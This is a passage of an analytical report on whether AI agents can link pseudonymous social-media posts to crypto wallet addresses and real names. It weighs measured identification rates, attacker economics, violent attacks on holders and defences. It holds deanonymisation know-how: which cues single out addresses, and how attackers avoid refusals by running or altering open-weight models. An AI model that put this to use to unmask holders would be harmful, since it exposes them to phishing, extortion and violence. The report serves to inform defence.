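information gain = log₂(N ÷ k)

N is the number of addresses at the start, k is the number left, and the gain is in bits. The researchers started with the 216,376,711 Ethereum addresses that had been active by the end of 2024, excluding those that belong to programs. Narrowing these down to one takes log₂(216,376,711), or 27.69 bits.

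The table shows the average gain from several cues. The last column converts each average back into a number of addresses by dividing N by 2 to the power of the gain.

| What the attacker knows | Average gain (bits) | Addresses typically left |
|---|---|---|
| Month of a transaction | 5.79 | 3.9 million |
| Day of a transaction | 9.82 | 239,000 |
| Hour of a transaction | 13.91 | 14,000 |
| Transfer of a token with over 100,000 users | 8.36 | 659,000 |
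| Transfer of a token with 5,000 to 10,000 users | 14.93 | 6,900 |
| Exact amount of a transfer | 24.66 | 8 |
| First four and last four characters of the address | 27.69 | 1 |

The typical numbers are geometric means, which can hide large differences between people. If one person is the only match and another is one of 10,000 matches, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is about 5,000.

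The exact amount of a transfer left a single address in 70% of cases. The average gain implies that roughly a thousand addresses typically remained in the other 30%, probably because so many people transfer round amounts. Someone who mentions sending 1 ETH could therefore be any of many people, but someone who copies a figure with six decimal places from their wallet may have identified their address in one sentence. An approximate amount gives much less information than an exact one.

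The last row shows that hiding the middle of an address in a posted screenshot protects very few people. The eight characters left visible were unique for 99.8% of addresses, but the researchers measured this on a 1% sample to save computing time. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion combinations, so they should be unique for about 95% of all 216 million addresses.

### When two cues add up

Suppose someone's posts reveal the day they first used Ethereum and that they have used a popular token. On average, the first day gives 11.20 bits of information and leaves about 92,000 possible addresses. The token alone gives 6.32 bits and leaves about 2.7 million, or one address in 80.

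If people who started on that day were as likely as anyone else to have used the token, one in 80 of the 92,000 would remain, or about 1,150 addresses. The cues would then be independent, and their gains would add up to 17.52 bits. The researchers measured 17.90 bits for the pair, which leaves about 885 addresses. (Their text describes the extra 0.38 bits as the improvement over either cue alone, but their own figures show that it is the improvement over the sum.)

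Gains add up only when cues are independent, because otherwise some of the second cue's information is already in the first. Publishing a program on Ethereum is fairly rare, so knowing that someone has done it gives 8.10 bits and leaves about 789,000 addresses. Knowing that they have made at least ten transactions gives 3.41 bits alone. An attacker who added the two gains would expect about 74,000 addresses to remain, but about 459,000 do, roughly six times as many. Most people who publish programs there are presumably active users, so learning that they made ten transactions rules out few of them.

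An attacker probably can't rely on the opposite effect, where two cues together give more information than the sum of what each gives alone. The researchers combined cues at random instead of taking both from the same address. This is clear because when they paired a first day of activity with a day that had a transaction, only 499 of 1,000 combinations fitted any address, since nobody can make a transaction before their first day. Two true cues about a real person should on average overlap at least as much as independent ones, so the extra 0.38 bits may come from the random pairing.

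### Days and tokens in someone's history

Someone who posts for years may reveal many small details without ever giving an exact amount. Smirnov and colleagues tested two kinds of detail. In one experiment, the attacker knew several days in 2024 on which an address had sent at least one transaction. The researchers left out addresses with more than 250 transactions that year, many of which belong to bots or exchanges. In the other experiment, the attacker knew several tokens that the address had sent at least once, each with more than 50,000 users.

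| Days or tokens known | Typically left, days | Unique, days | Typically left, tokens | Unique, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361,000 | 0% | 268,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 14,100 | 0% | 2,070 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 84 | 0% | 30 | 25.5% |
| 7 | 10 | 1.7% | 11 | 39.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 59.2% | 4 | 52.2% |

Seven days and seven tokens typically left about the same number of addresses, but tokens singled out far more people. Token collections vary more in rarity. Some people hold a unique combination, while many others hold common ones. When seven tokens did not identify someone, about 56 addresses typically remained.

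The token results are also somewhat noisy. Five tokens identified slightly fewer people than four did (25.5% against 27.5%). Another true fact about the same person can never enlarge the anonymity set, so the drop must come from testing different addresses in each round.

Both experiments cover unusually active people. The bottom row of the token results includes only addresses that have sent ten popular tokens, and many holders have never owned that many. The cues in this test are also tokens an address has sent, so they wouldn't fit the address of someone who writes that they own five tokens but has never moved them. An attacker could search for balances instead, but the 25.5% figure doesn't measure how well that would work.

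The day results need similar care, because an attacker who wanted to learn ten days would have to find posts that point to ten separate transactions with the right dates. A post such as "just bought more" gives a date only if the purchase happened that day and appeared on the blockchain. If the writer bought the coins on an exchange and left them there, the exchange records the purchase only in its own books.

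### The Celsius simulation

The researchers studied customers of Celsius, a bankrupt lender whose records became public. They found that an attacker who knew the day, token and exact amount of a deposit could potentially narrow 85.7% of depositors down to one address.

For ethical reasons, Smirnov and colleagues didn't use the leaked files. They took 11 addresses that the blockchain search site Etherscan labels as belonging to Celsius and collected records of the token deposits sent to them. They then treated the day, token and amount of each deposit as if they had come from the leak, and counted how many depositors matched them.

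| What the attacker knows about a deposit to Celsius | Depositors typically left | Unique |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 723 | 0.01% |
| Token | 1,349 | 0.09% |
| Day and token | 52 | 0.60% |
| Exact amount | 1.39 | 74.98% |
| Exact amount and token | 1.33 | 76.82% |
| Exact amount and day | 1.14 | 84.83% |
| Exact amount, day and token | 1.13 | 85.68% |

The exact amount narrows down the address the most. Adding the day raises the share of unique matches by about ten percentage points, and adding the token raises it by less than one more point. Without the amount, the attacker can almost never identify a single address.

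These results are about leaked financial records and would be badly misleading as an estimate for social media posts. Unlike a tweet about buying "some ETH", a company's records give exact amounts, are usually true, and in this case came with customers' names. The attacker also knows from the records that the person used Celsius, which rules out almost everyone else on Ethereum before the search begins.

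Even for leaked records, 85.7% may be too high. The simulated records matched the blockchain perfectly because they came from it, but a company might record a late-night deposit under the next day's date. If Celsius used exchanges' deposit addresses, some of the addresses in the simulation could be among them, and an attacker would have to trace back another step to find the customer's own address. Smirnov and colleagues don't discuss this.

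In an earlier study of web trackers, Goldfeder and colleagues made 21 real purchases with Bitcoin. For 10 of them, the price and approximate time matched only one transaction. For 17 of the purchases, a tracker was also on the payment confirmation page, where it could record the time more precisely, and 14 of those matched only one transaction. Matching by amount and time can therefore work very well on real payments, but here too the details came from software that recorded them, not from what people chose to write.

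### Looking for cues in tweets

To find out how often people post cues, Smirnov and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to search 10,000 tweets about crypto from January 2020 to April 2021 for the types of cue on their list. The model also grouped cues that seemed to concern the same event or address and rated their credibility.

It found at least one cue in 23.81% of the tweets, and those tweets averaged 3.63 cues. Nearly half of the cues were mentions of a token that somebody held, used or transferred. Addresses and exact balances, which can identify someone almost by themselves, were much rarer.

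The choice of tweets probably inflated the number of token mentions, because every tweet contained a cashtag, a dollar sign followed by a token's abbreviation, such as $ETH. The researchers also didn't remove bots, spam or scams. An automated account that claims to have made a fortune on a new token may count as revealing a cue, even though the transaction may never have happened.

A bigger gap is that the researchers counted cues per tweet, not per person. They drew tweets at random from the whole collection, so the results don't show how many users reveal five tokens or ten transaction days over several years. Those numbers are needed to connect the cue counts with the experiments on anonymity sets, because a single mention of a popular token typically leaves hundreds of thousands or even millions of possible addresses.

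The language model's accuracy is also uncertain. The researchers first tested three models on 300 posts written by language models, half of which contained cues. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a post contained a cue 99% of the time, and found all the types of cue in 86% of the posts that had any. Two smaller models were almost as good at noticing that a cue was present, but one found all the types in only 55% of those posts and the other in 80%.

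Real tweets were much harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output on whether a cue was present matched the researchers' hand labels for 265 of 300 tweets (88%). The model recovered every cue in only 7 of 23 tweets (30%). With so few tweets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 51%.

The 88% agreement may be only weak evidence that cues can be detected reliably. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers found cues in only those 23 tweets. If so, just 7.7% of the 300 tweets contained any, and a program that always answered "no cue" would have agreed with the researchers 92% of the time.

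The 23 may instead be only the tweets in which both the model and the researchers found cues. The researchers and the model disagreed on 35 tweets, so the researchers could have found cues in up to 35 more. The share of tweets in which they found cues by hand would then be at most 19%, still below the 23.81% that the model found in the larger sample.

The lower figure seems more likely. In the main study the model flagged 23.81% of tweets, which would be about 71 of the 300 in the check. With only 35 disagreements, it can have flagged at most 58, and only if every disagreement was a tweet that the model flagged and the researchers did not. In that case the researchers found cues in 23 tweets, or about 8%. So the closer the model's flagging rate in the check was to its rate in the main study, the closer the researchers' own figure was to 8%.

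The hand labels aren't perfect either. When Smirnov and colleagues examined where their labels differed from the model's, they found that they had missed some valid cues the model caught. They had also read more into some tweets than the model did, for instance by assuming that somebody who praised a token also owned it. The 23.81% figure is therefore best read as a rough upper estimate for this collection. An attacker with a newer model could probably extract cues more reliably, but no model can tell for certain whether someone who praises a token owns it.

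### From a unique match to the right person

In all of the experiments on anonymity sets, the researchers assumed that the cues were true, so if only one address fit every cue, it had to be the right one. In an attack based on posts, a unique match can easily be wrong. Suppose someone writes that they bought exactly 412.5 LINK on Monday, but they bought it on an exchange and never withdrew it. If one stranger moved 412.5 LINK on the blockchain that day, the attacker would find only that stranger's address.

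The researchers also assumed that each person has only one address. Many people have several, perhaps one for savings and another for trading. If someone's posts describe transactions from both, no single address will fit all the cues, and strict matching will return either no address or someone else's. Address clustering might partly solve this problem, and Smirnov and colleagues suggest combining it with matching in future work.

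All of their measurements come from Ethereum. The older studies suggest that amounts and times should work in much the same way on Bitcoin. Account cues would probably work less well there, because Bitcoin wallets often create new addresses for change, so the day an address was first active may be a poor guide to when its owner started using Bitcoin. Ethereum has also grown since the end of 2024, and each time the number of addresses doubles, an attacker needs one more bit of information to single one out.

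Most importantly, the researchers didn't trace anyone's posts to a confirmed address. To test this directly, researchers could recruit people who discuss crypto online and ask them to disclose their addresses privately. They would show the attacker only the posts, then count how many addresses it found, how many it got wrong and how often it abstained. Without such a test, there are no precision and recall figures for linking posts to addresses.

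An agent could plausibly do the whole process. Smirnov and colleagues used a language model only to read the tweets, and matched the cues with ordinary database queries on a public copy of the blockchain. An agent could read years of posts, discard remarks that look like jokes or boasts, work out which date "last Tuesday" refers to, convert dollars into tokens and run the queries.

Several 2026 projects use agents to investigate blockchains, but they focus on tracing funds. *LOCARD* (2026) describes a framework in which an agent gathers evidence as it goes instead of following a fixed tracing procedure. In *ABF-Bench*, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide a set of investigations with checkable answers and suggest that developers could use it to train and test agents. *AMLBench* (2026) tests agents on real money-laundering incidents and aims to cover whole investigations, not only separate predictions.

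As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have tested whether an agent can find someone's wallet address from their posts. Skill at tracing stolen funds wouldn't necessarily carry over, because a theft investigator usually starts with a transaction known to be part of the crime, while an attacker who starts with a post must first find the right transaction among everyone else's.

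## Whether the steps add up to a named wallet, and what that is worth to an attacker

A pseudonymous crypto holder's exposure depends mostly on what their social media account reveals. If the account displays a wallet address, an attacker only has to find the owner's name. If it only mentions trades or holdings, the attacker has to find the address as well. If it contains nothing about transactions, the attacker can't use the posts to find the address.

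### Accounts that display an address

Some people put a wallet address or an ENS name in their profile so that others can pay them or look at their tokens. Anyone can then see the wallet's balance, so an attacker lacks only the owner's name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* is directly relevant here because it measured how often an agent can name the person behind an account.

The agent named 67% of the Hacker News users but only 25% of the Reddit career posters. The researchers describe the Hacker News profiles as "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts," so the 25% figure is probably a better guide to how often an agent could name ordinary crypto holders.

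A low success rate offers little protection, because the attacker can choose whom to look for. Suppose someone collects 10,000 accounts that display a wallet address, sorts them by wallet balance and runs the agent on the richest 500. At $1 to $4 per account, this would cost $500 to $2,000. If the agent correctly named one owner in twenty, the attacker would have 25 names, each with a known balance.

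Some displayed addresses are misleading. Anyone can paste a rich stranger's address into a profile. Most of the addresses that Chen and Norman collected from Reddit were empty and had never been used. A careful holder may display an address with little in it and keep their savings at another, but if they have ever spent coins from both in one Bitcoin transaction, an attacker can use clustering to find the savings.

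### Accounts that mention trades or holdings

When an account only talks about coins, the attacker needs two successes: the right name and the right address. A rough estimate multiplies results from two separate experiments. The February agent named 67% of Hacker News users, and Smirnov and colleagues found that knowing five tokens an address had sent singled it out 25.5% of the time:

0.67 × 0.255 ≈ 0.17

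If every account revealed five such tokens, the attacker would get both the name and the address for about 17 accounts in 100. Other measured figures give very different answers:

| Whose accounts | What the posts reveal | Named | Address singled out | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | Exact amount of one transfer | 67% | 70% | 47% |
| Hacker News users | Five tokens | 67% | 25.5% | 17% |
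| Reddit career posters | Five tokens | 25% | 25.5% | 6% |
| Hacker News users | Two tokens | 67% | 5.2% | 3% |
| Reddit career posters | Two tokens | 25% | 5.2% | 1% |

The table covers only people who reveal the relevant cue, and nobody has counted how many do. If one account in ten reveals five tokens, 17% of those accounts is less than 2% of all accounts.

Even for people who reveal five tokens, the 17% estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because it assumes that they are as easy to identify as Hacker News users who weren't hiding their identities, that they sent all five tokens from one address, and that their remarks are true and the attacker reads them correctly.

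Multiplying the two figures also assumes that people who are easy to name are no easier or harder than others to match to an address. The combined figure would be 25.5% if the agent could name everyone with a unique address, and zero if it could name none of them. The true figure is probably somewhat above the product, because someone who overshares about their job may overshare about their trades too.

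Wrong answers accumulate as well. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 accounts. At the Hacker News rates, the agent gives 743 names, of which 669 are right. Suppose also that cue matching singles out an address for a quarter of the accounts, and that a fifth of those addresses belong to strangers because of false or misread remarks. (These matching rates are invented.) The attacker then has about 186 pairs of a name and an address, but both halves are right in only 134 of them:

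0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

So 28% of the pairs are wrong, although neither step was wrong more than 20% of the time. If the attacker then guesses each owner's other addresses and is right 80% of the time, only 58% of the complete results are correct. Some of the mistakes would attribute a rich stranger's balance to a person who owns very little.

A careful attacker could use one step to check the other. If the agent names someone in Lisbon but the address is active only at night there, one of the steps is probably wrong. The check doesn't help when both steps rely on the same false information, for example when someone invents a whole life as a successful trader.

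As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have measured the whole route from a pseudonymous post to a named person's address, so the 17% is a calculation rather than an experimental result.

### Accounts that reveal nothing about transactions

Someone who writes about gardening and never mentions cryptocurrency gives an attacker nothing to compare with the blockchain. An agent may still find their name, but the blockchain doesn't record names. Smirnov and colleagues say that people who disclose no cues are not exposed to their attack.

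People who don't post cues publicly may still reveal them in conversation. The same researchers note that an attacker could use social engineering, meaning deception or manipulation, to get a target to do this. For example, a friendly stranger who asks which tokens someone owns may get an answer that the person would never have posted.

A company can also reveal details that its customers never made public. In the Celsius simulation, details like those in the company's public records singled out an address for about 86% of depositors, five times the estimate for people who mention five tokens. This requires no agent and no posts, so staying quiet online doesn't protect against this kind of leak.

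### Cheap agents and missing data

Protos treats the danger to wallets as obvious, largely because each attempt costs so little, and there is a good argument for that view. As Paleka and colleagues put it, "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation," and agents have removed much of that effort. Every step also exists in some form, so combining them into one tool probably wouldn't require any further scientific advance. Somebody may well have built such a tool already without telling anyone. Smirnov and colleagues expect automated extraction to make large-scale attacks more feasible. They add that the attacker only reads public data, so nothing on the blockchain would warn the target.

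The main objection is that making an agent cheaper doesn't give it the information it lacks. If someone's posts fit 30 addresses, a cheaper agent will find the same 30. Tracing companies can often do better because they have data that outsiders lack. Chainalysis says on its product page that it has identified more than 180,000 entities, according to *AI Cops Are Now Tracking Crypto Transactions Through the Dystopian Blockchain Panopticon* (Torpey, 2026). Even with such data, people still do much of the work of identifying who owns an address.

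On present evidence, the cost argument holds for accounts that display an address and for people who post exact amounts. For most others who mention their trades, a lack of information is a bigger obstacle than cost. Cheap agents still make a difference to this group because they can search a million accounts for the few hundred that reveal enough to link them to a wallet, which nobody would pay human investigators to do.

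The need for human judgment is also weaker protection than it sounds, because a scammer can act on a guess that is right half the time and doesn't have to prove who owns an address, as a prosecutor does in court.

### Tracing stolen money

The openness that exposes holders also helps people recover stolen coins. In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), which examines a link to North Korea, calls it the largest hack in crypto history. The stolen funds started on nearly a dozen blockchains and spread across tens of thousands of addresses. The thieves kept moving them over bridges, which are services that transfer value between blockchains. A bridge interrupts the trail because coins disappear from one ledger and matching ones appear on another.

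According to Torpey, Chainalysis's investigators traced the funds with Chain, a workspace in which AI agents search the company's data. They asked it to find the corresponding bridge transactions instead of going through each blockchain by hand. One customer reported that Chain had cut a 45-minute investigation to five minutes. These accounts come from the company's own launch material, which has much more about speed than accuracy. TRM Labs, Elliptic and Crystal Intelligence also announced AI investigators in 2026.

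Agents speed up tracing, but police often still need an exchange's customer records to name a thief or fraudster. Tracing can be useful even without a name because companies can freeze the coins. Crypto companies froze billions of dollars' worth after the Binance hack.

An agent like the one in the February preprint might help identify fraudsters who have written many pseudonymous posts. But professional criminals are presumably more careful than the people in the experiments, so the measured success rates are a poor guide to how many of them it would identify.

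Torpey criticises this trend and argues that traditional banks now offer more privacy than crypto. Anyone can see every transaction on a public ledger, while a bank's records are available only to the bank and whoever can legally demand them. Government interest also extends well beyond stolen funds. In July the US immigration enforcement agency ICE awarded TRM Labs a $94.7 million contract for crypto-tracing software and support. ICE had earlier asked suppliers about using AI agents to retrieve data and work out which records refer to the same person or organisation.

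### What a target is worth

A public balance lets an attacker pick out rich targets before paying for a search. It also tells them how much to demand, and makes it harder for a victim to pretend to own less. Whether a search is worth its price depends on a simple sum:

expected profit = chance of success × amount taken − cost of the attempt

Suppose a search costs $4 and finds the right person one time in four. One in 200 of the people found then falls for a phishing message, which tricks them into giving up their keys or passwords, and loses $5,000. The attacker takes in an average of 0.25 × 0.005 × $5,000, or $6.25, per search, for a profit of $2.25. If each search cost $284, the average price of a human investigation in the December study, the attacker would lose about $278 per search.

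CertiK (2026), a blockchain security company, recorded an average of about $2.4 million per violent attack on crypto holders in the first half of 2026, counting ransom demands and frozen funds as well as stolen coins. Kidnappers who hope for millions could already afford a few hundred dollars for an investigator. Cheaper searches therefore probably matter most for phishing and online extortion, which can be profitable only if finding each target costs very little.

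### Violence against known holders

"Wrench attack" is the crypto industry's term for using force or threats to obtain coins. Olejnik explains in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that these attacks appeal to criminals because people who keep their own keys can move their money quickly and without a bank. An attacker only has to force the owner to make a transfer and doesn't need to break any security system.

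CertiK counts attacks that it can verify from public sources:

| Attacks | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 39 | 52 |
| In France | 10 | 33 |
| Outside France | 29 | 19 |
| Home invasions | 1 | 20 |
| Kidnappings | 12 | 16 |

The worldwide total rose by a third only because of an increase in France, as attacks elsewhere fell by about a third. CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* counted 72 attacks in all of 2025, 75% more than in 2024.

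The true numbers are certainly higher. France's interior minister reported 77 crypto-related physical incidents in the first half of 2026, more than twice CertiK's count for France and up from 45 a year earlier. Some victims never go to the police, and police may record an attack as an ordinary robbery. Part of the concentration in France may come from fuller reporting, since the French press and courts publicise many of these cases.

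In one attack near Paris in March 2026, intruders beat or threatened a couple into transferring about €900,000 in bitcoin. In April, kidnappers in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days and demanded 10 million USDT, a token worth about a dollar. CertiK reports that the family paid 3 million and that the authorities later froze and recovered 2.46 million of it, so tracing and freezing funds can limit the loss even after a victim has paid.

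Estimates of the money involved vary with what they include. CertiK's total for the first half of 2026 is $124 million, almost 12 times its figure for the same period of 2025. The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026) notes that this total is not the criminals' profit, because it includes money they never received or couldn't keep. Chainalysis estimates that about $30 million was lost in the same six months, or $107 million with failed attempts included, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026).

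Chainalysis's figures also show a less clear trend. Its totals, including attempts, were $316 million for 2024 and $180 million for 2025, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). At its rate so far, 2026 would end above 2025 but well below 2024. A few very large ransom demands can change any of these totals, so the number of attacks is probably a better measure of the danger to holders.

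These counts exclude phishing and online extortion. Smirnov and colleagues list both as dangers to someone whose address becomes known, but don't measure how often either happens.

### How attackers found their victims

CertiK describes attackers who research a target before approaching them. They may combine leaked databases, tax and exchange records, and social media profiles with ENS names and public wallet activity. The use of ENS names and wallet activity gives some support to people who fear that their wallet addresses could make them targets. But CertiK doesn't say how often attackers used each source, and it sells security services to the kind of people it is warning.

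The specific examples mostly involve records that already contained names. French authorities alleged that a tax employee had sold confidential information about crypto investors to criminals. Decrypt's *Wrench attacks rocket* (2026) reports that Chainalysis also pointed to an alleged breach of tax records that exposed wealthy holders. The exchange Kraken disclosed that customer-support insiders had recorded systems showing client data and that someone had then tried to extort the company. A breach at the French agency that issues identity documents exposed the details of up to 19 million people. CertiK could not establish how many attacks relied on information from insiders.

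According to CertiK, criminals used to depend heavily on people who showed off their wealth on social media or appeared at crypto conferences. Attackers also threaten holders' relatives, and may identify them from social media, company biographies or conference photographs. An agent like the one Paleka and colleagues built, which sometimes found hidden relatives and home addresses, could make this easier. For someone whose name has already leaked, such threats may be a more immediate danger than having a pseudonym unmasked.

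No publicly documented attack on a crypto holder seems to have involved AI deanonymization as of early December 2026. The timing of attacks doesn't suggest a connection with the February preprint either. CertiK recorded 15 attacks in January 2026, before the preprint, up from nine in January 2025. It recorded nine in May and June combined, down from 15 in the same months of 2025.

The nearest known case is VOLTA, Windows malware that Cisco's security researchers described in the autumn. It steals passwords, payment data and the secret phrases that restore a wallet's keys. According to Whale Alert's *Cisco Talos Says VOLTA Malware Uses Claude, Gemini and Kimi* (2026), the malware also has AI models estimate how rich each victim is, so the attackers can focus on the most valuable ones. The models work from data stolen from infected computers, so they don't have to find out who wrote a post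 or who owns an address.

Criminals are using AI more in general. *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged to Enable Crypto Crime* (Faridi, 2026) reports that TRM Labs scores AI adoption across crypto crime at 54 out of 100, up from about 28 in 2024. That score combines many kinds of crime, so it doesn't show how often criminals use AI to find crypto holders.

The lack of a documented case is fairly weak evidence that none has happened. Phishing victims rarely learn how the sender found them, and an agent that reads public pages leaves little for the police to find. Still, a stolen tax or exchange record can give a criminal a verified name, a home address and proof that the person owns crypto. Anyone able to buy such records has little reason to piece the same facts together from forum posts. The new method is therefore probably most dangerous to people whose records have not leaked but who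 talk freely about their coins under a pseudonym.

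## What users, platforms, model providers and blockchains can do

An attacker who starts from someone's posts needs both a name and a wallet address to expose a wallet. Reliably hiding either would be enough to prevent this, but no defence does so, and researchers have tested hardly any defences on people who write about crypto.

### Habits that make a wallet harder to find

| Habit | Link it weakens | Evidence | Cost |
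|---|---|---|---|
| Keep amounts and dates vague | Post to address | Knowing only the month leaves about 16 times as many addresses as knowing the day | Less informative posts |
| Keep addresses off a lasting pseudonymous profile | Post to address | No direct test, but the attacker loses a ready-made match | Harder to receive tips or show off tokens |
| Use separate addresses for public and private funds | Address to address | No direct test | Extra fees and more keys to back up |
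| Share fewer personal details | Account to person | The February agent named far fewer of the people who tended to write in general terms | Less personal conversation |

Smirnov and colleagues recommend that people avoid sharing exact amounts, which often single out an address. They also suggest software that would scan posts for risky details, though they didn't build or test it. Vague remarks still reveal more as they accumulate. In the team's measurements, knowing seven days on which a wallet made transactions narrowed the search about as far as knowing one exact amount.

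Separate addresses protect privacy only if money never moves directly between them, because a single transfer on the public ledger links them. Funding both from an exchange avoids the visible transfer, but the exchange then knows about both. Wallet software can also reveal that two addresses have the same owner, so using a second wallet program is safer than adding a second address in the same one. For people with small holdings, the risk of losing a key may outweigh the gain in privacy.

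### Why deleting old posts helps only in part

Deleting a post hides it from an agent that reads the live website and keeps it out of data that others collect later, but it doesn't remove existing copies. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) notes that several large public archives already contained the Reddit comments used in the study.

Language models may also have learned from a post before its author deleted it, and Desai and colleagues point out that deletion doesn't remove the writing from existing models' weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Wen and Li found that two of the open-weight models they tested, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, often searched for the right name before it had appeared in any search result. When they reran those cases without web access, the models still identified about 80% of the people.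 They estimate that removing only the evidence on the web would leave roughly half of these two models' successes intact. Everyone in that test had publicised themselves online, so the share is probably lower for someone with few readers.

### Software that rewrites posts

Ordinary anonymization tools mask fixed categories such as names and phone numbers, but leave many of the clues that language models use. Staab and colleagues give the example of a student who mentions walking over to see the "left shark" after final exams. The comment doesn't include a place name, but it suggests Glendale, Arizona, where the left shark was part of the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show.

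Their alternative uses two language models. One guesses facts about the author, such as age, job and location, and the other rewrites whatever gave those facts away. They repeat this until the first model can't guess anything or they reach a set number of rounds. On 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the facts correctly from the original comments, 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure tool had masked them, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. After three rounds, the model guessed only 1.3% of cities correctly, but it still got 46% of countries right.

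Each round of rewriting with GPT-4 cost up to $0.035 per comment, so five rounds on an account with 1,000 comments would have cost up to $175. The February agent's search for an account's owner cost only $1 to $4. Newer models should make rewriting cheaper, and people can run some of them on their own computers to avoid sending their posts to an AI company.

Staab and colleagues tested whether a model could guess facts, and did not let it search the web for a name. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, ran the harder test on 53 of the Anthropic interviews. An earlier attack had already narrowed each of them to one person or a small group. Three different agents then tried to identify the speakers from rewritten transcripts:

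| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a standard masking tool | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the team's own method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

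The last column measures how many connections between speakers' backgrounds and what they said a reader could still recover. AURA has a model with web access look for details that could identify the speaker, then replaces only the passages containing them. A version that looked for just eight standard kinds of personal fact let the agents identify 3 to 14 speakers, so most of the protection seems to come from finding the right details to hide.

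*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using texts about 100 invented people based on US census data. It counted a person as re-identified if a language model recovered an identifier such as a phone number, or if the remaining facts gave a better than one-in-five chance of picking the right person from the US population.

| Tool | Re-identified, facts stated plainly | Facts in unusual form | Facts only implied |
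|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's anonymization prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Staab and colleagues' method, told exactly what to hide | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| The same method, told a third of what to hide | 44% | 64% | 22% |

Azure achieved its low rates partly by deleting harmless text. Presidio's failure rate on plainly stated facts was 48% in English and 88% in Spanish, while GPT-4.1 did about equally well in both languages.

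Neither Krčo and colleagues nor Staab and colleagues included coin amounts, transaction dates or tokens among the facts a tool had to hide. A tool could therefore score perfectly in their tests and still leave a phrase like "412.5 LINK on Monday" in a post.

Another weakness is that nearly all rewriting methods protect each text separately, while attackers combine all of an account's posts (*Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, 2026). If a tool misses an identifying clue in one post per 100, an account with 800 posts still contains eight clues. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports that several rewriting tools had a negligible effect when the attacker was an AI company trying to recognise its users from their prompts.

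Putting false details in a text prevents identification better than masking names. Wen and Li tested both methods on 143 of their made-up interviews, each with a speaker whom at least one model had identified. On average, twelve model set-ups identified 75.1% of the speakers from the original text. Masking names reduced this to 62.0%, although Kimi K3 still identified 85.3%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced the average to 34.2% while changing less than 1% of the text. But some models flagged the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details can also point to a stranger, who may then receive the threats or scam messages.

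### Limits on copying user data

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* proposes that websites limit how fast anyone can request user data, detect automated copying (scraping), and restrict bulk exports. These measures would make it harder to link an account to a person, but the researchers didn't test them.

Rate limits should hinder the bulk attack much more than the web-searching agent. If a site allows 100 requests a minute and reading an account takes ten, copying 89,000 accounts would take about six days and copying a million would take about ten weeks. Reading one account would take six seconds. An attacker could get around the limit by spreading the requests over many connections or using an existing archive.

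Tighter limits on data access make research harder. Reddit and Twitter restricted free access to their data in 2023, which cut off academics who had relied on it. In 2025 Reddit began blocking the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages, saying that AI companies were taking posts from the archive. Having fewer archived copies makes deletion more effective, but it leaves historians and journalists with less evidence of what people wrote.

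As a compromise, Wen and Li keep their transcripts and answers private but plan to let other researchers test models through a controlled service. This could work for specially prepared datasets, though whoever runs the service also decides which researchers can use it.

### Refusals and monitoring

OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid users from profiling others or aggregating their private information without permission. This rule targets attempts to link an account to a person, but it protects people only if the model refuses the request or the company notices the violation.

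Refusals proved unreliable in the February preprint's tests, and later results are mixed. Krčo and colleagues found that GPT-5 often refused to guess personal facts, while Li and colleagues saw no refusals. In the authorship tests by Desai and colleagues, every model refused for fewer than 2% of texts. That low rate may be acceptable, since asking who wrote a published short story is harmless. More worryingly, Claude Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 26% of Reddit comments when accessed through one product and 1% when accessed another way, so users of the same model may get very different levels of protection.

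A company that builds a product on a model can also instruct it not to identify people. When Wen and Li added such an instruction, average accuracy on the 143 interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. One set-up of GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 95.1% to zero, while Llama 4 Maverick named slightly more people with the instruction than without it. When models withheld the name, they had still found it during their search in 37% of cases, and in 58% they described the speaker's job, institution or other distinguishing details. The instruction may stop a curious customer, but an attacker who builds their own agent can leave it out.

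Monitoring is difficult because each step of an attack looks like ordinary work. For example, companies summarise profiles, compute embeddings and rank candidates when recruiting staff. This is why the February researchers are pessimistic about detecting misuse.

False alarms add to the difficulty. Suppose a provider handles a million such tasks a day and 100 of them are part of attacks. A detector that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms alongside 90 correct ones. Reviewing them all would be expensive and would expose many innocent users' work to company staff.

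Attackers can avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own hardware, and can alter the model to remove its refusals. They would lose little accuracy by switching to such a model, judging by Wen and Li's main experiment.

### Wallets, mixers and private coins

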